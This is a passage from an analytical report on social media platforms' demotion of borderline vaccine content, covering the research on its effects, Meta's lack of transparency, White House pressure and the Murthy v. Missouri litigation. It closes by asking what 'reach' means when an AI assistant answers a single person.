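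YouTube claimed a much larger effect than any of these. In December 2019 it announced that US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation "coming from non-subscribed recommendations" had dropped by 70% on average. It compared four weeks in September and October with January 2019, when it first acted, and had made more than 30 changes in between.

Outsiders could not check the number because YouTube did not identify the videos it had penalised. Gillespie, crediting the researcher Becca Lewis, notes that the category contains only the videos YouTube itself identifies. The number would therefore leave out any harmful video that YouTube's systems missed, including one whose maker had learned to avoid detection.

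The figure also leaves out people who reached the videos through search, subscriptions or links on other sites. If, say, 40% of the watch time had come from non-subscribed recommendations, a 70% drop there would have cut total watch time by only 28%.

Faddoul and colleagues came closest to an independent check. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of about 1,080 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They ran more than 8 million of these recommendations through a classifier for conspiracy theories. In tests, the classifier caught 86% of conspiratorial videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

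Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and 3% at their lowest in early June 2019. That fall is broadly consistent with YouTube's claim. However, when Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, they found that the improvement had partly reversed. By early 2020, conspiracy videos were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced its changes.

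The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube suggested to someone with a long history of watching conspiracy videos. They also measured conspiracy theories in general. The results for vaccines may have been better than average, because the researchers credited YouTube with effectively filtering out claims that vaccines cause autism. They also found few videos about flat-earth theories, miracle cures or the September 11 attacks, the three examples in YouTube's announcement, and suspected that YouTube monitored well-known topics more closely than others.

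Because YouTube left the videos online, people could still post links to them elsewhere. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compares sharing on Twitter and Reddit after YouTube's January 2019 announcement with the trend projected from before it, over about eight months in all. Sharing of the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified fell by about 0.7% a day on both sites, a rate that would halve it in roughly 100 days.

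The spread model would predict this, because fewer people came across the videos on YouTube and so fewer shared them, even though every link still worked. Sharing of mainstream news videos rose over the same months, so people had not simply lost interest in YouTube. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the researchers counted shares, not views.

Buntain and colleagues also found a side effect on Reddit, where sharing of videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories rose by about 16% after the announcement. Sharing on Twitter did not change significantly. They suggest that the channels may have switched to milder videos that YouTube would still recommend. Alternatively, YouTube may have filled the vacant recommendation slots with milder videos from the same channels. If so, the company reduced the reach of the worst videos but helped their makers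 find an audience.

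## Whether lower reach changed vaccination decisions

Facebook demoted borderline vaccine posts because it thought they discouraged vaccination. The studies of demotion counted views, likes and shares, but did not track whether users got vaccinated. The best available substitute combines evidence on how many people saw such material with evidence on how much it changed their minds.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did this for Facebook in a study published in *Science* in May 2024. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) presents the study as a test of the common claim that social media misinformation was to blame for low vaccine uptake in the United States.

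### Views multiplied by persuasion

The researchers defined a link's impact as the number of people who saw it multiplied by its effect on each of them. A mildly worrying headline that reaches tens of millions of people can therefore have much more impact than a persuasive hoax that nobody sees.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online survey experiments that measured persuasion among 18,725 Americans in all. In one, 8,603 people answered questions about their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other, 10,122 people did the same with 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.

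Some headlines had much larger effects than others. To find out why, the researchers asked other people to rate the headlines on how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted they were, and on whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how harmful each headline made the vaccine seem. This gives some support to Facebook's decision to sort borderline posts by their likely effect on readers rather than by whether they were false.

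The researchers then used public ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. People had publicly shared each link more than 100 times on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and Facebook had released data on how many users viewed each one.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, and this small audience limited their effect. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so the average user saw a flagged link 8.7 / 233 = 0.037 times. At 1.5 points per view, that is roughly 0.056 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. For unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, they estimated about 2.3 points per user, or 46 times as much, because far more people saw these links, though each was less persuasive than a flagged one.

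The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The headline described the doctor as healthy and mentioned that the CDC was investigating. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the story was viewed 54.9 million times, more than six times the total for all flagged links. If the headline was only half as persuasive as the average debunked item, it would still have lowered vaccination intentions by 54.9 / 233 × 0.75 = 0.18 points per user, more than three times the estimate for all the flagged links.

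Whether this story was misinformation depends on the definition. The facts were accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, count misleading claims as misinformation. They object that the headline implied the vaccine had killed the doctor when there was no evidence of that at the time. Most people who saw the story on Facebook probably never reached the caveat, because more than 90% of people read only the headline when browsing social media, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

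### What the estimate of 3 million assumes

Allen, Watts and Rand also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen this material. Allen called the figure "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The estimate starts by applying the 2.3 points to 233 million users, which gives about 5.4 million people who would otherwise have intended to get vaccinated. The final figure is a little over half of this, presumably because the researchers allowed for people who say they will get vaccinated but don't.

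Even with that discount, the estimate assumes that a change in intention changes behaviour in a predictable way. Someone who has just read a frightening headline may answer "probably not" in a survey and still accept the vaccine when a doctor offers it two months later. Reviewing the wider research, van der Linden and colleagues found that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, smaller ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions. Few studies measured behaviour. People retelling the result often lose the distinction between intention and behaviour. For example, *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people talk about fake news, presents the 2.3 points as a fall in vaccination rates.

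The estimate also assumes that the effects of separate headlines add up. The average user saw nearly 12 links about COVID-19 vaccines in those three months, and the calculation gives a fifth alarming headline as much weight as the first, which is probably too much. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repeating a statement makes people believe it more, but that the largest increases come in the first few exposures. If fear of vaccines builds in a similar way, simple addition overstates the total effect.

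There are other reasons to doubt the number. Survey participants looked at a headline because they were asked to, whereas people scrolling through a feed may barely notice it. Someone who missed the *Tribune* story on Facebook might still have heard about the doctor on television. On the other hand, the data covered only links and left out videos, photos and text that users posted directly, as well as the comments that worried Facebook's own staff.

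The 46-fold gap is more reliable than the 3 million figure, because inattention and weak follow-through would shrink the effects of both flagged and unflagged links. People saw the unflagged links more often, so diminishing returns would narrow the gap somewhat, but they seem unlikely to close it.

### What the result implies for demotion

Flagged links may have had a small audience because few people would have seen them anyway, or because Facebook's penalties worked. VaccineNation quotes the researchers as crediting "some combination" of the two. Facebook said a flagged link lost 80% of its reach. If that figure is right, the flagged links would have had about 43.5 million views without the penalty, and their impact would have been around 0.25 points per user instead of 0.05. The penalty would therefore have helped, but even without it, the unflagged links would have had about nine times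 the impact of the flagged ones. The flagged links would have needed roughly 400 million views to match the unflagged links' impact.

The study offers some support for demoting flagged falsehoods, but it suggests that most of the influence came from grey-area material that fact-checkers had not flagged. The data come from January to March 2021, when Facebook's demotion of borderline vaccine content was at most just beginning, so they give a rough idea of how much influence there was for that policy to prevent. The table divides the 3 million in proportion to each group's estimated impact.

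| Change in what users saw | Extra vaccinations, at most |
|---|---|
| No views of flagged links | about 65,000 |
| 12% fewer views of unflagged vaccine-sceptical links | about 350,000 |
| Half as many views of unflagged vaccine-sceptical links | about 1.5 million |

The 12% comes from Facebook's ranking test and may not hold for borderline links. All three figures are also based on the 3 million and share all its weaknesses. Still, a modest reduction in borderline links would do more than eliminating what remained of the flagged links.

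Much of the grey area was accurate journalism. Facebook's policy covered true stories about side effects, but demoting a major newspaper's report of a death under official investigation would have been a different matter from demoting a comment. Kristen Panthagani, a physician, argues in Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?* that doing so "would backfire". Vaccines do very occasionally kill people, as when the Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a rare clotting disorder, and doctors need reports of deaths to find such problems. Panthagani would leave a viral story's reach alone and attach a note explaining how rare such deaths are and whether anyone has established the cause. This is a clinician's judgement about public trust rather than an experimental result, but multiplying views by persuasion leaves out any loss of trust.

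Allen told Walsh that society might or might not accept lower vaccination in exchange for free expression, and that the study at least lets people see how large that loss is. Rand placed more of the responsibility on editors and thought they should ask whether a headline will give readers a false impression as well as whether it is true. A better headline would have reduced the harm without hiding the story from anyone.

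### Evidence from vaccination records

In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) used vaccination records rather than survey answers. They collected 26 million COVID-19 tweets that they could trace to a US county, and a classifier marked 2.2 million as antivaccine. They estimated each county's exposure to antivaccine tweets from how often its residents retweeted people in counties that produced many of them.

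Their model extends the standard equations for an epidemic. It divides the people who can still catch the virus into those willing to be vaccinated and those unwilling. Willing people become unwilling at a daily rate

γ = γₑE + γₚ

where E is the county's recent exposure to antivaccine tweets, γₑ is the effect of each unit of exposure, and γₚ covers all other causes. If the tweets made no difference, γₑ would be zero. The researchers' best estimate was 0.21, with a 95% credible interval from 0.16 to 0.26.

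On this basis they calculated that antivaccine tweets led about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021. That is less than 3% of the 27 million people who, according to the model, became unwilling over those months.

This is better evidence than a simple correlation. When the researchers shuffled the exposure figures among counties, the effect disappeared, as it should if the pattern of exposure mattered. They also accounted for each county's initial hesitancy. But nobody assigned counties to see more or fewer antivaccine tweets. Counties whose residents retweet the same people may also watch the same television channels and listen to the same politicians, so some of the effect attributed to Twitter could come from those sources. The study also examined exposure in general, not any attempt by Twitter to reduce it.

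A study in Italy by Carrieri and others, cited by Van der Linden and colleagues, similarly found that media coverage of the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation. It seems likely that what people see can affect whether they or their children get vaccinated, but it is harder to say how much of that effect a ranking penalty can prevent.

### What happened when Facebook deleted posts

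We might expect removing posts to have had a larger effect than demoting them. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) studied what happened after Facebook began deleting vaccine misinformation in late 2020. They identified 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines, and gathered about 710,000 posts from November 2019 to February 2022. They used the first year's posts to project what would have happened without the new policies, then compared that projection with what did happen. They also compared antivaccine pages and groups with provaccine ones.

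| | Posts, compared with projection | Engagement, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Antivaccine pages | 51% lower | No clear change |
| Antivaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Provaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Provaccine groups | No clear change | No clear change |

There were far fewer antivaccine posts, but overall engagement with them did not clearly fall. Provaccine pages lost posts too. By the end of the period, 12 of the 102 provaccine pages and 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages were gone. The remaining antivaccine material on pages also got worse in some respects, with a larger share of posts on topics such as severe reactions to the vaccines.

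Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's design. Only administrators can post on a page, but they can link to other pages, so followers who lose one page can easily find the next. Any member can post in a group. Several antivaccine groups and pages regularly shared the same link within 33 seconds, so if Facebook deleted one copy, others remained. When it broke up these networks, new groups formed and reconnected them. Members could also push a surviving post up other people's feeds by reacting to it. The researchers' simulation matched the later data best when they assumed that deletions moved demand for antivaccine posts to the remaining pages and groups without reducing it.

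The finding on engagement is weaker than it may sound. For antivaccine pages, the margin of error runs from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, so the policy could have had a large effect that the study did not detect. The 33% rise in antivaccine groups did not differ significantly from the change in provaccine groups, of which there were only eight. The timing also complicates the finding, because Facebook tightened its rules just as the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived, when interest in vaccine side effects would have surged under any policy.

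*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a similar pattern. In its sample, vaccine-sceptical communities' share of tweets rose from about 25% before Twitter began moderating COVID-19 content to about 60% by the end of 2022, despite deletions and a five-strike system for repeat offenders. Part of that rise may reflect vaccinated people losing interest in the subject.

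Both studies test removal, not demotion. Facebook was already demoting some vaccine misinformation before the Broniatowski study began, so the study shows at most what deletion added. Its explanation suggests that demotion would do little to stop committed opponents of vaccination, who can go straight to the pages they follow. But most of them had presumably already decided, while demotion mainly affects people who come across posts by accident and are more likely to be undecided. Engagement inside antivaccine groups is therefore weak evidence of whether demotion changed anyone's decision.

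### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have demoted borderline vaccine posts for a random set of users and then checked whether more of them got vaccinated. In *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, Leonforte, Nicosia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of media use and information campaigns. Of these, 26 were surveys taken at a single point in time and four were randomised trials, and the reviewers call for more research to establish cause and effect.

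Simulation is another way to approach the question. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen on Twitter if users watched short videos about common manipulation techniques. It takes the effect size from a YouTube experiment and assumes that the effect would carry over to Twitter and last a month. A similar model could include demotion, but this one predicts outcomes such as retweets, so researchers would still have to estimate how many vaccinations a retweet prevents.

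Only the platforms could easily run the real experiment, because they control the ranking, and it would need to be very large. Suppose that 60% of people would get vaccinated anyway and that demotion added 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 350,000 extra vaccinations among 233 million users. A company would need about 1.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If demotion halved the views of sceptical links and added 0.63 points, about 95,000 people in each group would be enough.

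Facebook's 2021 test of comment demotion covered roughly 57 million accounts, which was a large enough sample, but the company probably had no record of who got vaccinated. It could have asked users, though some would not have answered truthfully. It could also have varied the ranking by county and used public vaccination figures, but there are only about 3,000 US counties and their vaccination rates differ widely, so an effect of 0.15 points would probably have been too small to detect.

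## Secrecy, suppressed true posts and government pressure

It is unclear how many vaccinations Facebook's demotion policy added, but its drawbacks are better documented. Facebook seldom told people that it had demoted their posts, and some of those posts were true. Facebook also tightened its rules while White House officials were pressing it to do more.

### What Facebook told the people affected

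Shadowbanning originally meant making someone's posts invisible to everyone except their author. Many users now apply the word to any undisclosed loss of reach, which has caused a lot of confusion. In 2018 Twitter denied shadowbanning anyone in the original sense but acknowledged that it ranked some tweets lower than others. Facebook's demotion of borderline vaccine posts wasn't shadowbanning in that sense either, because friends could still find the posts. But the author's experience was similar, because fewer people replied and Facebook gave no reason.

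If a fact-checker had rated a post false, its author could see the label and work out why fewer people were seeing the post. A borderline post usually had no such label. Users also could not appeal a demotion, as the Oversight Board pointed out in *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, its April 2023 opinion on Meta's pandemic rules.

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. Meta therefore judged about one removal in twenty to be a mistake. The real share was probably higher, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. No comparable figure exists for demotions, because users could not appeal them.

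Facebook could also temporarily demote a post while it waited for a fact-checker, especially if the post was spreading fast. Meta told the Board that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in this queue, and that most posts in the queue were not false. It gave no evidence for the second claim. If that claim was right, many of the posts Facebook demoted this way were accurate, and no fact-checker ever cleared them.

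Secrecy also affected readers, which was the focus of the D.C. Attorney General's investigation. The office examined whether Meta had described its rules honestly, not whether the rules were right. It found that Meta's announcements about removing misinformation led users to expect to see very little of it. Meta knew that people counted misleading posts as misinformation, but it never defined the word on its help page. It described some borderline categories there as "certain other vaccine content", without saying whether it considered them misleading or what it would do with misleading posts outside those categories.

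Meta answered the charge of secrecy by saying that it had announced the policy. By December 2021 it had announced the outline, but people who read the announcement still couldn't find out whether Facebook had applied the policy to their own posts. Meta also cautioned that its researchers had written the studies for colleagues who understood their limitations. That is a fair warning about the studies' numbers, but it doesn't affect the finding about the help page, because anyone could read that page.

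Meta also refused to tell the attorney general which accounts had broken its vaccine rules, and the dispute lasted almost two years. The District's highest court ordered Meta to comply in September 2023, three months after the company stopped demoting borderline vaccine content.

Companies often argue that explaining a penalty helps people evade it. This argument is strong for spammers, who routinely test the limits of filters, but weaker for vaccine posts. The group administrators whom Facebook notified kept sharing much the same links as before.

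Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which explicitly covers demotion, requires platforms to explain many decisions to restrict the visibility of a post. The platform must give the user who posted it a specific statement of reasons, including the facts behind the decision, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The largest platforms have had this duty since August 2023.

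The duty to explain restrictions might not have covered borderline vaccine posts even if it had come earlier. It applies when a platform restricts a post because the post is illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms, and Meta maintained that borderline posts broke no rule. A regulator could argue that a published policy of demoting a certain kind of post is itself one of the platform's terms. If that argument failed, a company would have to explain its decision to users whose posts broke its rules, but could demote other users' posts without explanation.

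### Posts that were true

In a March 2021 email, Facebook told the White House that it was trying to reduce the spread of "often-true content" that discouraged vaccination, including people's stories about their own and their families' experiences. Justice Samuel Alito quoted parts of the email in his dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about government pressure on platforms. Facebook also promised to remove groups, Pages and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensationalised content of this kind. It could therefore remove a group because of posts that it would have left up individually.

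Facebook staff spoke with the office of the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, on a call in July 2021. According to internal communications described by Fox News, an employee said on the call that Facebook demoted posts about negative side effects and posts asking whether vaccine mandates were government overreach. The employee added, "That's not false information, but it leads to a vaccine negative environment."

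This is the best evidence that Facebook demoted objections to mandates, which the leaked framework placed in its lowest tier. It isn't conclusive, because the employee was talking to officials who wanted Facebook to do more and may have made the policy sound broader than it was. But if the description was accurate, Facebook was demoting some opinions about government policy that made no medical claim.

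In Facebook's defence, demotion kept these posts online when others wanted them removed. In April 2021 Slavitt, the White House's senior adviser on the pandemic response, objected to a joke post suggesting that vaccinated people would one day be entitled to compensation. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, described Slavitt as "outraged" that the company had not removed it. Clegg replied that removing such a post would be a significant incursion into free expression. Meta's removal rules also exempted many personal stories if the post named the person concerned and made no sweeping claim or call to action.

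There is also a statistical argument for demotion. Few people post about an uneventful injection, and fewer still respond to such a post. A feed that ranks by engagement will therefore show bad reactions far more often than they happen, even if every story in it is true. Demotion can offset that distortion, but it reduces the reach of people who described their experience accurately, even though Facebook's own ranking exaggerated how common such experiences were.

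A company also has trouble limiting false claims about side effects without limiting similar true ones. The Oversight Board described an exchange in which Meta asked a public health authority whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was no evidence that they did, but noted reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in male adolescents and young adults. A reviewer or classifier applying this advice has to distinguish heart attacks from myocarditis, but many people who write about their symptoms will not.

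Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist, campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account for 90 days after she shared an article about myocarditis in vaccinated teenagers. This was a harsher penalty than demotion. The justices did not consider whether the article was accurate, but the link between mRNA vaccines and myocarditis was well established by May 2022.

### The laboratory-leak theory

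Facebook also limited posts about the origin of the virus, which was uncertain. Early in the pandemic, it began demoting posts that supported the laboratory-leak theory, about a year before its short-lived rule against calling the virus man-made. The two claims are different because a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory, but internal emails show that staff used the two descriptions loosely.

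In July 2021, two months after Facebook dropped the removal rule, Clegg asked why the company had adopted it. A colleague answered that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more", and added that Facebook should not have done it. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024) reproduces this exchange. It also quotes Zuckerberg telling senior staff in June that Facebook will "often regret it later" when it compromises its standards because of pressure from an administration "in either direction".

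Alito notes in his dissent that the FBI and the Department of Energy later judged a laboratory origin likely. Other US intelligence agencies disagreed, so it is more accurate to say that Facebook treated an open question as settled than that it suppressed a true claim. Demotion did less damage here than removal, because people could still find and discuss the posts. But Facebook treated an unresolved scientific question as a conspiracy theory for about a year, and demotion reduced the number of people who might have noticed the mistake.

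### What the White House asked for and what Facebook changed

Slavitt and Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, sent most of the White House's messages to Facebook. The justices in *Murthy* agreed on what officials had written but disagreed about what it proved. The table follows the account in Alito's dissent, except for one reply about groups, which comes from the majority opinion.

| 2021 | What officials said or asked for | What Facebook did |
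|---|---|---|
| March | Flaherty accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" about vaccine hesitancy on its site | Promised to reduce the spread of vaccine-hesitant posts and to remove groups that mainly promoted alarming ones |
| April | A White House official suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation | Replied that it had already stopped recommending all health groups |
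| April | Flaherty asked why Facebook had not removed a popular Tucker Carlson video | Said that the video broke no removal rule and that it would demote the video instead |
| May | Flaherty forwarded outside proposals for tougher penalties | Declined some of them at first, but demoted more kinds of content, more strongly |
| July and August | The Surgeon General called for "much more aggressive action", and President Biden said that platforms were "killing people" | Strengthened demotion of posts rated "Partly False" or "Missing Context", and made it easier for an account to lose reach |

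White House officials sometimes hinted at consequences. Slavitt told Facebook in March that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In May the press secretary called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned the president's support for antitrust enforcement. After the "killing people" remark, the White House said it was reviewing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

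The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee concluded in a report that the White House had coerced Facebook, YouTube and Amazon. The report's best evidence is what employees wrote at the time. In an internal email of 2 August 2021, a Facebook employee wrote that the search for more aggressive policies was "stemming from the continued criticism of our approach" by the administration. Clegg had written in July that Facebook should think creatively about how to respond to officials' concerns, "given the bigger fish we have to fry" with them. The bigger issues included the rules on transferring data across borders.

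The Committee found a similar pattern at Amazon and YouTube. Amazon demoted anti-vaccine books by labeling them "Do Not Promote" one week after the White House first complained about them. YouTube sent the White House a draft of its September 2021 vaccine rules and asked for comments.

The government's lawyers argued that officials may inform, criticise and persuade private companies as long as they do not threaten them. They also argued that the companies made their own decisions, and there is good evidence for this. The platforms consulted outside experts as well as officials, and several times they told the White House that a post it had flagged did not break their rules. Facebook had begun demoting vaccine misinformation in 2019, under the previous administration.

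The evidence also conflicts on timing. The Supreme Court's majority found that Facebook expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. But a Facebook employee later attributed the laboratory-leak part of that expansion to "tense conversations with the new Administration". The employee may have misremembered the order of events, or the court record may have left out earlier conversations. In its own report, the Committee calls this change pre-emptive, which suggests that Facebook was partly guessing what officials would want.

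The emails are strong evidence that pressure made Facebook's August 2021 rules tougher, but much weaker evidence that Facebook would have left borderline vaccine posts alone without it. Whether the pressure amounted to coercion is a separate, legal question.

### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the settlements

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users, including Hines, sued federal officials in 2022 to stop the government from pressing platforms to remove, "shadow-ban", "de-boost" or otherwise limit lawful speech. A federal district court agreed and issued a broad order, which an appeals court narrowed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by six votes to three.

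The majority ruled only on standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that Hines came closest to establishing standing. But Facebook had started reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House campaign began. By the time she joined the suit in August 2022, officials' messages about COVID-19 had "slowed to a trickle".

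The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. Barrett accepted that the government "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' choices. Alito, joined by two other justices, thought the campaign was plainly unconstitutional. He argued that Hines had to show only that penalties on people like her were a predictable result of the campaign.

Under the majority's test, a plaintiff has to show that an official pressed a particular platform about a particular subject before the platform acted. This is especially hard for people whose posts a platform has demoted, because they may not know when it happened, or whether it did. Louisiana and Missouri complained that Facebook had flagged and "de-boosted" a state legislator's post about children and the vaccine, but the claim failed because they never said when.

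The case went back to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, and the parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, after the Trump administration had taken over the government's side. For ten years, the court's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish platforms unless they remove posts or reduce their reach, "including through altering their algorithms". Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong.

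The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five social media services. It does not cover any AI developer or bind the White House, whose staff sent most of the messages in dispute. The parties agreed that it was not an admission of any fact.

Supporters have nevertheless presented the decree as proof of a censorship campaign. DiResta (2026) replies in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that no court made such a finding. She argues that the two sides were no longer real opponents because the new administration wanted to endorse the plaintiffs' account. Two of the original plaintiffs had by then left the case to take posts in the federal health agencies. By mid-May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had also settled *Berenson v. Biden*, another suit over alleged pressure on social media companies. As of these settlements, no court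 had issued a final ruling on whether the 2021 campaign was coercion.

### How the policy ended

In mid-2022, Meta asked the Oversight Board whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19 or demote and label them instead (Meta, 2022). In *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, Clegg (2022) wrote that the situation had changed. Meta told the Board that reliable information had become easier to find, that vaccines and milder variants had made the disease less deadly, and that some health authorities were treating the pandemic as less severe.

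The Board advised Meta to keep removing about 80 false claims while the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted, but to start reassessing each of them. It had several objections to demotion as a substitute:

- It was hard to tell how much reach a post would lose, especially if it came from a group or an account with a large following.
- Meta appeared to have no data on how many fewer users would see a demoted post.
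- Users could not appeal, which the Board considered unfair.

Demotion is a milder penalty than removal, but the Board was more comfortable with removal, partly because users could see and challenge it. Its doubts about reach are reasonable, though they apply most to people who already follow the source of a post.

The Board wasn't convinced by labels either. In a test, Meta showed its neutral COVID-19 labels to some users without limit, to others less often and to others not at all, and found no significant difference in how much misinformation circulated. Warning screens over posts rated false or altered seem to have worked better, since only 10% of Facebook users clicked through them, though 43% of Instagram users did. The screens also depended on fact-checkers, who could not keep up.

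The World Health Organization ended the global emergency in May 2023. On 16 June, Meta announced that it would keep removing COVID-19 misinformation only in countries that still had an emergency declaration. Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reported that the rules would no longer apply in the United States.

Meta stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in the same month. It most likely did so because it regarded this policy, too, as an emergency measure, judging from the timing and from its help page, which had described the policy that way. The Board had reviewed Meta's removal of false claims and did not recommend any change to the treatment of borderline posts. Political pressure may also have contributed, because *Murthy* was already in the courts and the House Judiciary Committee was demanding Meta's emails, but there is no direct evidence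 that it did.

Zuckerberg wrote about the earlier pressure in an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Committee's chairman. He said Meta was "ready to push back if something like this happens again", according to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter*. He also wrote that the decisions to take content down had ultimately been the company's own.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, stop demoting posts there because of fact-checks, and let users write corrective notes instead. It said that fact-checkers had been politically biased and that its systems had limited too much legitimate speech. Many observers inferred that Meta was also responding to Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg and was about to return to office. Trump said "Probably" when a reporter asked him whether Meta was responding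 to those threats.

The January change did not cover posts that Facebook demoted without a fact-check, such as those with sensational health claims. Meta dropped its guideline on those claims in July 2025. Its January complaint about limiting too much speech would also explain that decision, but the complaint was about its moderation in general, so applying it to health posts is an inference.

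## What "reach" means when an assistant answers one person

A post's reach is simple to define, but an assistant has no posts, and each of its answers usually goes to one person. We need to work out what "reach" could mean for an assistant before asking whether it should limit the reach of a contested claim.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

A platform ranks what other people have written, while an assistant writes its own text. One of the best objections to demotion is that it takes an audience away from the writer, as it did when Facebook demoted a patient's accurate account of myocarditis. This objection doesn't apply when an assistant leaves such an account out of an answer, because hardly any author loses out, apart from websites it might have cited. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI has no rights because it is not conscious. If so, the reader has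 the most to lose from an omission.

Because an assistant writes its own text, it lacks the platforms' usual defence. Gillespie points out that demotion depends on separating what a platform stores from what it recommends. An assistant stores no claims for people to browse, and the model writes everything in an answer. The closest an assistant can come to hosting a claim is to describe it without endorsing it.

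Platforms also demoted posts that users had not asked to see. Facebook once justified its stricter standards for recommendations by noting that recommended posts don't come from accounts the user chose to follow. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who asks a question. The closest precedent may be Tumblr. Gillespie notes that it used to let people post and tag pornographic images but returned no results to anyone who searched for the tag. An assistant that left a claim out of its answer to a direct question would be doing something similar.

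Assistants do push some material, though. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 8 of 15 people looking for health information relied on the assistant's suggested follow-up questions to continue the conversation instead of thinking up their own. An assistant's offer to explain vaccine injuries to someone who asked about clinic opening times is much like a recommendation.

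People can still find a demoted post, but an assistant's answer doesn't show which claims it left out. *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square and gets an account of parades and national celebrations. The account could be entirely true, but OpenAI classed it as a violation because it evades the point of the question.

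The user could still look elsewhere, but may not think to. *Position* (2026) contrasts search engines, which show competing sources for the user to compare, with assistants, which merge them into one answer. It argues that users who rely on the merged answer give up some control over how they form their beliefs. Participants in the study of health questions often took the assistant's answers as final. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health frequently made decisions based only on the replies. Participants also worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some states. These studies can't show how common such reliance is among users generally, but they suggest that an omission could easily go unnoticed.

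Researchers are better placed than users to notice when an assistant withholds information. Demotion is hard to measure from outside the platform, but anyone can ask an assistant the same question hundreds of times, or compare its answers about a vaccine with its answers about another drug. Refusals are the easiest to find. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) detects scripted refusals by counting identical replies to clearly different questions. Omissions are harder to find because the tester has to know what a complete answer would contain.

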